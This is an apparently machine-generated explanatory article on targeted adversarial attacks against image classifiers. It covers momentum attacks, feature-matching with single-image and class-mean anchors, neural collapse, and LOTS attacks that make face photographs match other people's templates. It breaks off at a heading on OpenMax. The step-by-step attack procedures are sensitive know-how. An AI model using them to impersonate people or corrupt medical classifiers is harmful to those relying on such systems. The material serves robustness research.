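# Adversarial attacks that target feature-space anchors and class prototypes

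## Targeted attacks, surrogate models and feature space

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image so slightly that people barely notice, yet the classifier gives it a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as "aircraft" for a photograph of a dog. Most targeted attacks adjust the image until the model's output score for the chosen label is high. Feature-matching attacks instead adjust the image until the model's internal representation of it is close to an anchor, a reference point that stands for the target class. The anchor can be the representation of one aircraft photograph or a prototype that summarises many of them. Much of the interest in this approach comes from the hope that the resulting images will also fool models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see.

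### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has three brightness values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total, each between 0 and 255. The first layer of the network computes weighted sums of neighbouring values and passes them through a simple non-linear function. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and there are often dozens of layers. The numbers that a layer computes for an image are the image's features at that layer. Early features tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to textures, parts of objects and whole objects.

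By the end the network has boiled the image down to a fairly short list $h$, which has 2,048 entries in the widely used network ResNet-50. The final layer turns this list into one score per class, the logit, by another weighted sum: $z_j = w_j \cdot h + b_j$ for class $j$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},$$

so that logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Most research on these attacks uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its standard set of 1,000 classes.

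A layer with 2,048 features maps every image to a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, called the layer's feature space. The distance between two points measures how differently the network represents the two images. An anchor is a point in this space, and a feature-matching attack alters an image's pixels to move the image's point towards the anchor.

### Perturbations, surrogates and victims

Let $x$ be the clean image, $y$ its true label and $x'$ the altered image. The difference $x' - x$ is the adversarial perturbation. The attacker has to keep it small, usually by requiring $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where the left side is the largest change to any pixel value and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common budget is 16 out of 255, about 6% of the brightness range. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any label other than $y$, while a targeted attack succeeds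 only if the model outputs the label $t$ that the attacker chose.

Computing a good perturbation takes a model whose weights the attacker has. That model is the surrogate. The victim is the model that the attacker wants to fool, and in the usual setting the attacker has neither its weights nor any chance to query it. The attack therefore relies on transfer, the success on the victim of a perturbation computed on the surrogate. Attackers need not find a ready-made surrogate. They can train one on the victim's dataset, or on other data drawn from the same distribution, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) points out in its account of a contest held in 2017. The same account puts the share of adversarial images that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. (Many papers call the victim the "target model", which has nothing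 to do with the target class.)

Two rates describe the outcome. For $N$ attacked images, with $v$ for the victim,

$$\text{targeted success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[v(x'_i) = t_i], \qquad \text{error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[v(x'_i) \ne y_i],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the victim mislabels 600 of 1,000 images and gives 90 of them the chosen label, the error rate is 60% and the targeted success rate 9%. Every targeted success is also an error, so the second figure can never exceed the first. Careful experiments start from images that all the models label correctly, because otherwise the victim's ordinary mistakes would inflate the error rate. The denominator matters as well. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural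 Networks*, describe the "fooling rate" as the most popular measure of transfer. By their formula it counts only images that already fooled the surrogate, which can flatter an attack that often fails there.

### The label-based attack

The standard targeted attack minimises a loss $J$ for the target label while staying within the budget:

$$\min_{x'} \; J(x', t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

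The usual loss is cross-entropy, $J = -\log p_t$, which falls as the surrogate's probability for the target class, $p_t$, rises. The attack changes only the pixels and keeps the surrogate's weights fixed.

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced the procedure that most later attacks reuse for this minimisation. It starts from the clean image, $x'_0 = x$, with an empty memory, $g_0 = 0$, and repeats two updates:

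$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x'_k, t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x'_k, t)\|_1}, \qquad x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}\big(x'_k - \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})\big).$$

In each pass, the attacker runs the current image through the surrogate and computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel value rose. The attacker divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries to put every step on the same scale, multiplies the running total $g$ by the decay factor $\mu$, and adds the normalized gradient to it. The update uses only the sign of each entry in $g$. Where the entry is positive, raising the pixel value would increase the loss, so the attacker lowers it by the step size $\alpha$. Where the entry is negative, the attacker raises it by $\alpha$. Finally, clipping returns any value outside the budget or the valid range from 0 to 255 to the nearest permitted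 one.

The momentum term is meant to damp updates that would otherwise swing back and forth. It does this by accumulating the directions of past gradients rather than their raw sizes, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. For example, suppose a pixel has a value of 120, with $\mu = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.6$, and its rescaled gradients over three steps are 3, −1 and 2 in some small unit. Without momentum, the value would go to 118.4, back to 120 and down again to 118.4. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, all positive, so the value falls steadily to 115.2.

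Dong and colleagues argued that plain iteration exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share. Their untargeted experiments fit this account. With ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16, images computed on Inception-v3 fooled a related network, Inception-v4, 22.8% of the time without momentum and 48.8% with it, although both versions fooled the surrogate every time. A single large step fooled Inception-v4 28.2% of the time.

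Momentum alone helps targeted attacks much less. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that it hardly improved targeted transfer, whereas randomly resizing and padding the image before each gradient computation helped a great deal. These random changes make it harder for the perturbation to depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. Momentum is nevertheless standard. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, uses it by default for several families of attack, including those that replace the usual loss. It allows 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. At 1.6 per step, 300 steps could move a pixel value thirty times as far as the budget permits, so long runs rely on clipping to keep the perturbation within the budget.

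The choice of loss also matters. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$. It is near −1 when the surrogate assigns the target class a low probability and shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds, so at $p_t = 0.99$ it has only about a hundredth of its initial size. Zhao and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the negative logit, $J = -z_t$, whose derivative stays at −1. In attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, another common network, the targeted success rates after 20 steps were similar, at 26.9% for cross-entropy and 29.3% for the logit loss. After 300 steps they were 42.6% and 72.5%. The shrinking gradient is probably not the whole explanation, since the update rescales each gradient anyway and then keeps only the signs. The gradients also differ in direction, because cross-entropy also lowers the logits of rival classes, while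 the logit loss only raises the target's.

### Why a chosen label is hard to transfer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first large test of whether target labels transfer between networks. They took 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all labelled correctly, and gave each a target label far in meaning from the true one. Untargeted adversarial images computed on one network fooled the others between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted adversarial images almost always got the target label from the network they were computed on, but another network gave that label in at most 4% of cases.

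The gap exists partly because, with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels, while a targeted attack needs one specific label. Distorting the image can be enough to produce some of the 999. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that at a budget of 16/255 a high untargeted success rate may reflect distortion that would hurt any model rather than a weakness the two models share. Distortion alone rarely produces a particular label. When Liu and colleagues added random noise in place of a computed perturbation, none of the five networks output the target label for any image.

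The arrangement of the classes also differs between models. Liu and colleagues plotted the labels that five networks gave across a flat slice of image space around one photograph of an anemone fish. The boundary around the correct label had much the same shape in all five, so a step that crossed it in one network usually crossed it in the others. Farther from the photograph, the networks disagreed on the labels, even among three versions of the same architecture. No network gave more than 21 of the 1,000 labels in the slice, so most target classes were absent from it. One slice around one photograph is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the success rates.

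Later work has narrowed the gap but has not closed it. Dong and colleagues computed targeted images on six networks at once, with a budget of 48, three times the usual one. A seventh network assigned the target label to 11% to 18% of these images if it was trained normally, and to less than 1% if its training had included adversarial images. The early pessimism was partly due to researchers stopping targeted attacks too soon, commonly after 20 steps or fewer. Even with long runs, success depends heavily on which network is attacked. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), a cross-entropy attack computed on ResNet-50 with randomly chosen targets succeeded 44.9% of the time on DenseNet-121, 30.5% on VGG-16 and 3.9% on Inception-v3. Zhao and colleagues had found almost the same figures four years earlier.

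The choice of target label also affects the success rate. The logit attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target was the class the model ranked second for the clean image, and 52.8% of the time when it was the class ranked last. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, the same attack removed the correct label from the returned list for 51 of 100 images and put the target label on the list for 18.

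Zhao and colleagues also ran the attack from random noise without limiting the size of the perturbation, and the resulting images contained recognisable traces of the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer depends on meaningful features that many models learn, whereas an untargeted attack can succeed with patterns that mean nothing to a person. This conclusion rests partly on visual inspection of the images, but if it is right, attackers have reason to target those features directly.

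### Replacing the label with an anchor

A feature-matching attack keeps the budget, the gradient steps and the momentum, and changes only the quantity to minimise. Let $F_\ell(x')$ be the surrogate's features for the altered image at layer $\ell$, and $a$ the anchor, a point in the same feature space. The attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; d\big(F_\ell(x'), a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

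where $d$ is a measure of distance. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, made this substitution in 2019, with the features of a single target image as the anchor.

The target label now enters the formula only through the choice of $a$, and the surrogate's layers above $\ell$ play no part in the gradient. The attacker therefore hopes the label will change but does not optimise for it directly. If $a$ holds the features of a real aircraft photograph, and everything above layer $\ell$ depends on those features alone, then a distance of zero would make the surrogate give the dog image the same output as the aircraft photograph. The budget normally stops the attack well short of zero. If $a$ is an average over many photographs, there is no such guarantee even in principle, because an image with those features may not exist.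 Neither case determines how a victim with different layers will classify the image.

*Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) uses "anchor" in a different sense. Its "Anchor Points attack" probes a black-box classifier for inputs that it accepts as legitimate, then perturbs and mixes those inputs without matching features.

The new objective leaves the attacker with four choices:

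- The anchor. It can be the features of one example, the average of a class, a point selected from several candidates, or a learned distribution in place of a single point.
- The layer. Features close to the pixels say little about the class, while those close to the output may be peculiar to the surrogate.
- The distance. Euclidean distance compares both the direction and the length of two feature vectors, and cosine distance compares only their direction.
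- The surrogate. In label-based attacks this choice alone can decide the result: with the logit loss and 300 steps, Zhao and colleagues reached a targeted success rate of 72.5% on DenseNet-121 from ResNet-50, and 13.2% on the same victim from VGG-16.

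## Matching the internal features of one target image

The simplest anchor is the feature vector of one real image from the target class. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao et al., 2016) showed that matching this vector works very well on the network that supplies the gradients. The Activation Attack (2019) adapted the idea to unseen networks, with strong results on ten-class datasets and weak results on ImageNet.

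### Feature adversaries

Sabour and colleagues call the image whose features the attack copies the guide. For a guide $x_g$, the attack minimises $\|F_\ell(x') - F_\ell(x_g)\|_2^2$, the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of features. It can change each pixel by no more than the perturbation budget, which they usually set at 10 out of 255. Their optimiser, L-BFGS-B, uses recent gradients to estimate how the slope of the loss is changing and chooses the direction and length of each step accordingly. It also enforces the budget by keeping each pixel value between a lower and an upper bound. Sabour and colleagues named the resulting images feature adversaries. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) lists the method as the "deep features attack".

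Most of the experiments used Caffenet, an early ImageNet classifier, and its layer FC7, whose 4,096 features feed directly into the class scores. Sabour and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of source and guide images. Caffenet assigned 95% of the perturbed images to the guide's class and none to the source's class. On several other networks, each attacked with its own gradients, between 97% and 100% of the perturbed images were assigned to the guide's class.

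The perturbed image's features came very close to the guide's. The table gives the average remaining distance between them as a share of the distance between the source and the guide. It also covers Conv2 (a layer near the input) and an untrained copy of Caffenet with random weights.

| Layer and weights | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC7, trained | 32% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
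| FC7, random | 52% | 26% | 13% | 4% |
| Conv2, trained | 79% | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| Conv2, random | 90% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

A perturbed image could lie close to the guide in feature space but in a direction where no real photograph lies, so a short distance does not prove that its features are ordinary. To check this, Sabour and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours among real images and centred it on the guide. The perturbed images fitted this distribution well. A second test, comparing the directions from each point to its neighbours, gave the same result. In 71 of 100 pairs on Caffenet, the perturbed image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours.

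A label-based attack produced adversarial images whose features poorly matched those of their nearest real neighbours. It also changed the network's internal activity less than feature matching did. Of the FC7 units active for the source image, the perturbed image or both, 39% were active for both after the label-based attack, compared with 12% after feature matching. A feature adversary's internal features therefore resemble those of a different real image, whereas a label-based attack can produce the wrong label with features that no real image has.

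That resemblance did not carry over to other networks. When Sabour and colleagues passed the 100 perturbed images from each network to the others, those networks misclassified 54% on average, but usually not as the guide's class. The random-weight results suggest one reason. With a budget of 10, the attack removed about three quarters of the FC7 distance in an untrained network, so an attack can match features without changing anything that a second network would recognise. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the architecture may be one significant cause of feature adversaries.

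The method also failed on some surrogates. With low-resolution or hand-drawn images, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. On a version of Caffenet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, matching at FC7 often stopped far from the guide, while an attack on the class scores still worked. They suspected that fine-tuning had left FC7 a poor general description of images, so distance in that layer was no longer a useful measure of similarity.

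Later work found the same weakness in vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) shows that plain gradient descent on the same squared distance can make an image's embedding match that of any other chosen image, with changes too small to notice. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (Shams, Islam and colleagues, 2025) applies the procedure to medical classifiers, for example to give a photograph of a healthy retina the embedding of a diseased one. The classifiers gave 73% to 86% of the perturbed images the target image's true label, depending on the dataset and settings.

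Shams and colleagues attribute the remainder mainly to the classifiers' own mistakes, which is plausible for three of the four datasets. For instance, on one set of retina photographs, the classifier labeled only 81.3% of clean images correctly, so even perfect copies of the target embeddings would have scored around 81%, and the attack scored about 75%. On the other retina set, the attack scored 73% to 74% against a clean accuracy of 87.2%. Incomplete matching probably accounts for part of that gap, because the average cosine similarity between the perturbed and target embeddings was 0.77, where 1 means the same direction.

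The one-image objective is still in use. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) includes it as a comparison attack on the image encoder of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. In all these transformer experiments, the attacker has access to the weights of the encoder under attack.

### The Activation Attack

Inkawhich and colleagues designed the Activation Attack for transfer. They considered L-BFGS expensive and replaced it with the momentum procedure from label-based attacks. The attack runs as follows:

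1. Choose a layer $\ell$ and cut the surrogate off above it, which leaves the truncated network $F_\ell$.
2. Draw a target class at random. From a small library of images of that class, take the one whose features lie furthest from the source's. The library held 100 images per class for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 20 per class for ImageNet.
3. Run the target image through the truncated network once and store its features as the anchor $a$.
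4. Compute the distance from the current image's features to the anchor, $J(x'_k) = \|F_\ell(x'_k) - a\|_2$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
5. Make one momentum update of the image, with this gradient in place of the gradient of the label loss.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times, then give the image to the victim.

The decay factor $\mu$ is 1, so past gradients keep their full weight. The step size is a tenth of the budget, so ten steps cannot exceed it, and clipping only has to keep pixels in the valid range. The main comparisons used a budget of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 18 out of 255.

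Inkawhich and colleagues give three conditions for this attack to fool a victim model. Moving the features must change the surrogate's decision. The victim must have learned similar features from similar data. The target class must also lie in roughly the same direction from the source image in both feature spaces, because otherwise a step towards the aircraft class in the surrogate could be a step towards another class in the victim.

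### One step by hand

Suppose an image has just two pixel values, $x = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the chosen layer computes the features $Wx$ with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first feature is the sum of the two pixels, and the second is their difference. Let the anchor be $a = (0.8, 0.4)$ and the step size be 0.1.

The features of the clean image are $Wx = (1.0, 0.0)$. They differ from the anchor by $Wx - a = (0.2, -0.4)$, a distance of $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.16} = 0.447$. The gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels is

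$$\frac{W^\top (Wx - a)}{\|Wx - a\|_2} = \frac{(-0.2,\; 0.6)}{0.447} = (-0.45,\; 1.34).$$

The first entry is negative and the second is positive, so the attacker raises the first pixel and lowers the second to bring the features closer to the anchor. Momentum has no effect yet because the running total starts at zero, and the new image is $(0.6, 0.4)$. Its features are $(1.0, 0.2)$, and the distance has fallen to $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.04} = 0.283$.

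With a budget of 0.1, the attack ends here because no permitted image has features closer to the anchor. With a budget of 0.3, the next two steps lead to $(0.7, 0.3)$ and then to $(0.6, 0.2)$, whose features are exactly $(0.8, 0.4)$. Real attacks nearly always stop short of the anchor, and whether the label changes depends on which class the surrogate assigns to the image reached when the budget or the number of steps runs out.

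The toy layer is linear, so the same matrix $W$ applies at every step. In a real network the corresponding matrix of derivatives changes with the image, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient at each step. Sabour and colleagues tried an attack that used only the derivatives at the source image, as if Caffenet were linear, and the distance to the guide at FC7 never fell below 80% of its original value. The full optimisation reduced it to 12% with a budget of 10.

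### Results with ten classes and with a thousand

Inkawhich and colleagues compared the Activation Attack with three label-based attacks, each computed on the same surrogate. The momentum attack was the strongest of the three in every case below. The victim is always ResNet-50, and the figures for the Activation Attack come from the layer that performed best in a sweep over the surrogate.

| Dataset and surrogate | Attack | Error rate | Targeted success rate |
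|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Momentum, label-based | 84.1% | 42.5% |
| | Activation Attack | 91.5% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | Momentum, label-based | 76.2% | 37.7% |
| | Activation Attack | 80.8% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Momentum, label-based | 47.7% | 2.25% |
| | Activation Attack | 80.6% | 2.57% |

The 75.1% targeted success rate on CIFAR-10 is high. If the victim's errors had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, its 91.5% error rate would have produced a targeted success rate of about 10%. The comparison with label-based attacks somewhat favours the Activation Attack, because picking the best of many layers after seeing the victim's outputs gave it chances that the other attacks did not have.

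In the supplemental material to the 2019 paper, Inkawhich and colleagues reported a further experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers with ten classes. They avoided this problem by choosing the layer from the surrogate alone, before testing on any victim. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the Activation Attack averaged 81.3% targeted success over five victims, compared with 71.0% for the momentum attack. With VGG-19, it averaged 81.0%, compared with 73.7% for the best label-based attack, projected gradient descent from a random starting point. The advantage is smaller than on CIFAR-10, but it holds for all ten pairs of surrogate and victim.

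On ImageNet, the advantage in targeted success is 0.32 percentage points. The test drew on 15,000 images, so this is a difference of at most 48 images. Choosing the best layer could easily account for it. The error rate, however, rose by almost 33 points. The attack pushed images out of their own class much more often than the label-based attack did, but hardly ever into the target class.

### Why one example was not enough on ImageNet

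Much of the failure occurred on the surrogate model, before transfer. On ImageNet, the Activation Attack made the DenseNet-121 surrogate predict the target label for only 20.1% of images, whereas the momentum attack did so for 99.99%. The Activation Attack's rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.8%. The ImageNet surrogate misclassified 98.1% of the images perturbed by the Activation Attack, so it assigned about 78% of all the perturbed images to a class that was neither the original nor the target.

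Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the attack's reliance on a single target image. The attack assumes that the network will label an image "aircraft" if its features are close to those of one aircraft photograph. That is a reasonable assumption with ten well-separated classes. With a thousand, the photograph may lie in a small or narrow part of its class's region, surrounded by other classes' regions, so an attack that stops partway can easily end in one of those. Their measurements support this explanation. They compared the angles between features for pairs of images from the same class and from different classes, and found that no layer in the ImageNet version of DenseNet-121 separated the classes well.

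The use of a single example cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Sabour and colleagues also used single guides, with a smaller perturbation budget, and reached the guide's class for 95% of pairs on ImageNet networks. Their setting differed from that of the Activation Attack in several ways. They matched features at FC7, where only the final weighted sum separates the features from the label. The best Activation Attack on ImageNet used a much earlier layer, in DenseNet-121, and the many layers above it could turn a leftover difference into a different label. Sabour and colleagues also chose their guides at random rather than by greatest distance, and they allowed up to 500 iterations in at least one of their main experiments. The Activation Attack's ten steps are few by present standards, since the benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows targeted attacks 300. No published comparison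 separates the effects of these differences.

Attacking a later layer would probably have fooled the surrogate more often, but it would not have solved the problem of transferring the attack to a victim model. On ImageNet, Inkawhich and colleagues found that perturbations from early and middle layers transferred better than those from late layers.

Of the images that the surrogate, DenseNet-121, assigned to the target class, the victim, ResNet-50, assigned only 8.6% to that class. The share was 2.25% for the momentum attack, so feature matching's successes transferred more often, but still too rarely to matter. Even if every image had reached the target class on the surrogate, the same transfer rate would have given a targeted success rate of only 8.6%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding share was 75.4%.

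Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this second loss to the models. Their CIFAR-10 versions of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 misclassified 5% and 7% of clean test images, and the ImageNet versions about 25% and 24%. They argue that less accurate models agree less on the relative positions of the classes, so the direction towards a class in one model does not reliably indicate its direction in another. The two datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so the experiment cannot isolate accuracy as the cause.

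An independent test was less favourable still. In *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran the Activation Attack on 5,000 ImageNet images with the same budget and 20 steps. Its targeted success rate from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 was 1.78%, against 2.44% for the momentum attack, and it trailed the momentum attack in all twelve pairs of surrogate and victim. However, Gao and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, and they took the DenseNet-121 features from a layer near the output, not from the earlier one that had worked best in 2019. Their main objection is to the Euclidean distance, which compares feature maps position by position and so can be large for two images of the same object if it appears in different places.

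Gao and colleagues also found that the Activation Attack succeeds far more often when the target class is already close to the clean image. When the target was the class that the model ranked second for the clean image, the attack from DenseNet-121 succeeded on ResNet-50 18.9% of the time, about ten times the rate for random targets, so a single example can be a usable anchor in such cases.

In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) listed reliance on a single, carefully selected example among the attack's limitations and called its ImageNet success rate low. The 2019 paper had already proposed aiming at the centroid of several target examples instead of at a single one.

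## Representing a whole class by an average or a learned distribution

A photograph of an aircraft also records the viewing angle, the colour of the sky and any background objects. An attack that copies the photograph's features uses part of its perturbation budget to copy these incidental details. Averaging the features of many photographs cancels out most of these details. A learned distribution can also describe classes whose examples do not cluster around a single point.

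### What averaging gains

Write the features of example $i$ from the target class as $f_i = m + e_i$, where $m$ is the true class mean and $e_i$ is the example's deviation from it. Let $s$ be the total variance of the class, meaning the expected squared length of a deviation. A single random example then misses $m$ by $s$ in expected squared distance. The average of $n$ independent examples, $a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i f_i$, misses it by

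$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a - m\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\|e_i\|_2^2 = \frac{s}{n},$$

because the cross terms between independent deviations average to zero. With $s = 100$, the expected squared distance is 100 for one example, 20 for five and 5 for twenty.

The average is also closer to photographs the attacker has not seen. A new photograph from the class has an expected squared distance of $2s = 200$ from one random example, but $s + s/n = 105$ from the average of twenty examples.

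Matching the average has the same effect as matching all the examples at once. For any feature vector $h$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|h - f_i\|_2^2 = \|h - a\|_2^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|f_i - a\|_2^2 ,$$

and the last term does not depend on $h$. An attack that minimises the squared distance to the average therefore follows the same gradient as one that minimises the mean squared distance to every example. It needs only one comparison per step, and the attacker computes the average once, without training anything.

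### How tightly networks gather a class around its mean

These formulas hold for any cloud of points. Whether the mean makes a good anchor depends on how a network arranges its classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three network architectures on seven standard datasets. They kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, and found four tendencies in the last-layer features:

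- The features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles to one another. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for a thousand.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class lines up with the class mean.
- The network's decision comes down to choosing the nearest class mean.

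They called this pattern neural collapse. If it were complete, $s$ would be zero and one photograph would make as good an anchor as the average of a thousand, so averaging can help only to the extent that a network clusters its classes without fully collapsing them. Complete collapse would also make label-based attacks and feature matching nearly the same at the last layer, because raising the target's logit would push the features in the direction of the target's mean.

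Networks seem not to collapse each class to a single point on images they were not trained on. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the variance within classes relative to the variance between them. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the features collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. The discoverers of neural collapse reported in AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022) that they did see it on test data, but at a much slower rate. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Hui and colleagues count it as collapse only if the variance vanishes as training continues on a fixed set of images. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) treats collapse as a matter of degree that begins before the training error reaches zero. According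 to *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, inspection of real feature layers does not support a collapse of each class to one point.

Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, measured how much information the class means carry in 36 pretrained models for images, sound and text. They scaled each class mean to unit length and assigned each example to the class whose mean had the largest dot product with its features, excluding the example when computing its own class's mean. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, this rule correctly classified 85.5% of images using features from DINOv3 ViT-7B, a large image model, and 79.2% using features from CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained to match images with captions. Its accuracy stayed close to that of a trained linear classifier.

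The classes were nevertheless far from collapsed. In DINOv3 ViT-7B, the typical distance from an example to its class mean was on average 1.5 times the length of the mean. For a class with that ratio, $s$ is 2.25 times the squared length of the mean. This is the expected squared error when one random example is used to estimate the mean. Averaging twenty examples reduces the error to about 0.11 times the squared length.

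Avidan and colleagues also found that the examples' deviations lean towards the mean of their own class and the means of a few rival classes, rather than scattering evenly in all directions. For the leopard class, the main rivals include the snow leopard, jaguar and cheetah. When they rotated the deviations at random around each class mean, keeping their sizes, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%, so the direction of the deviations caused the errors, not their size. They ran no attacks, but their results suggest that class means are useful reference points in very different models, and that an attack which stops short of the target's mean could easily end in one of a few similar classes.

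### When the mean falls outside the class

An average makes a poor anchor if the class has separate clusters. Suppose that half the aircraft photographs show planes in flight, with features around (0, 8), and half show planes on the ground, with features around (8, 0). Suppose also that the expected squared distance from a photograph to the centre of its cluster is 1. The class mean is (4, 4), which is 5.7 from either centre, so few aircraft photographs have features near it. If the features of lorries cluster around (4, 4), an attack that matched the mean perfectly would give the image the features of a typical lorry.

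Averaging more photographs would not help, because no aircraft lies at the class mean. The total variance is $1 + 32 = 33$, so the average of 330 photographs would have an expected squared distance of only 0.1 from that mean. A single photograph would at least lie in one of the two clusters.

This cannot happen in the features that feed directly into the surrogate's logits. If the surrogate labels every photograph in the average correctly, then $w_t \cdot f_i + b_t > w_j \cdot f_i + b_j$ for every example $i$ and every other class $j$. Averaging these inequalities shows that the mean satisfies them too, so the surrogate must assign it to the target class. This guarantee doesn't hold at earlier layers, because the non-linear layers that follow can assign the region between the two clusters of aircraft to lorries. The Activation Attack's perturbations also transferred best when they were made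 at early and middle layers. An attacker can instead use a cluster centre as the anchor or learn a description that allows for several clusters.

### Face recognition systems that store averages

In face recognition, the system itself often supplies the average. It computes a list of features, called a descriptor, for several photographs of a person and stores the mean as that person's template. A new photograph passes if its descriptor is close enough to the template. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, attacked such systems with a method they named layerwise origin-target synthesis. For a target vector $t$ and the features $F_\ell(x')$ at layer $\ell$, LOTS minimises

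$$L(x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|t - F_\ell(x')\|_2^2$$

by repeating the update

$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}\!\left(x' - \frac{\nabla_{x'} L}{\max |\nabla_{x'} L|}\right).$$

LOTS divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so one pixel value moves by one brightness level out of 255 and the others move in proportion. The momentum attacks instead move almost every pixel value by the same amount. LOTS keeps fractional pixel values between steps but rounds them before testing whether the image passes. It stops at the first success or after 500 steps.

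LOTS has no perturbation budget. Rozsa and colleagues judged how visible the perturbations were with a similarity score that aligns the original and altered images, then compares their local structure. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

The experiments used the VGG Face network and its dataset of 2,622 people, and built each template from up to 50 photographs. The attack started with one photograph of each of twelve actors, six in the dataset and six not, and tried to make each one match every other person in the dataset in turn. The results below are for the six actors outside the dataset, with similarity scores averaged over the six.

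| System under attack | Vector to match | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own classifier | 1 for the target person, 0 for everyone else | 98.4% | 0.983 |
| Network's own classifier | Target's mean descriptor | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| Euclidean distance to the template | Target's mean descriptor | 100% | 0.990 |
| Cosine distance to the template | Target's mean descriptor | 100% | 0.992 |

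The other six actors also reached every target on both distance-based systems. On the network's own classifier, each actor failed on 41 to 45 targets, who were largely the same people for every actor. Rozsa and colleagues suspected that those people were hard for the network to recognise in the first place.

They concluded that systems which compare deep features are easier to attack than the full classifier. The distance thresholds probably account for part of the difference. They were set so that one impostor comparison in 1,000 would succeed without any attack, so an ordinary photograph would match two or three of the 2,622 templates by chance. To fool the classifier, an image has to score higher for the target than for every other person. The attacker had the network's weights and the system's own templates, so these success rates are not evidence that the attacks transfer to other systems.

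### Defeating OpenMax with class means

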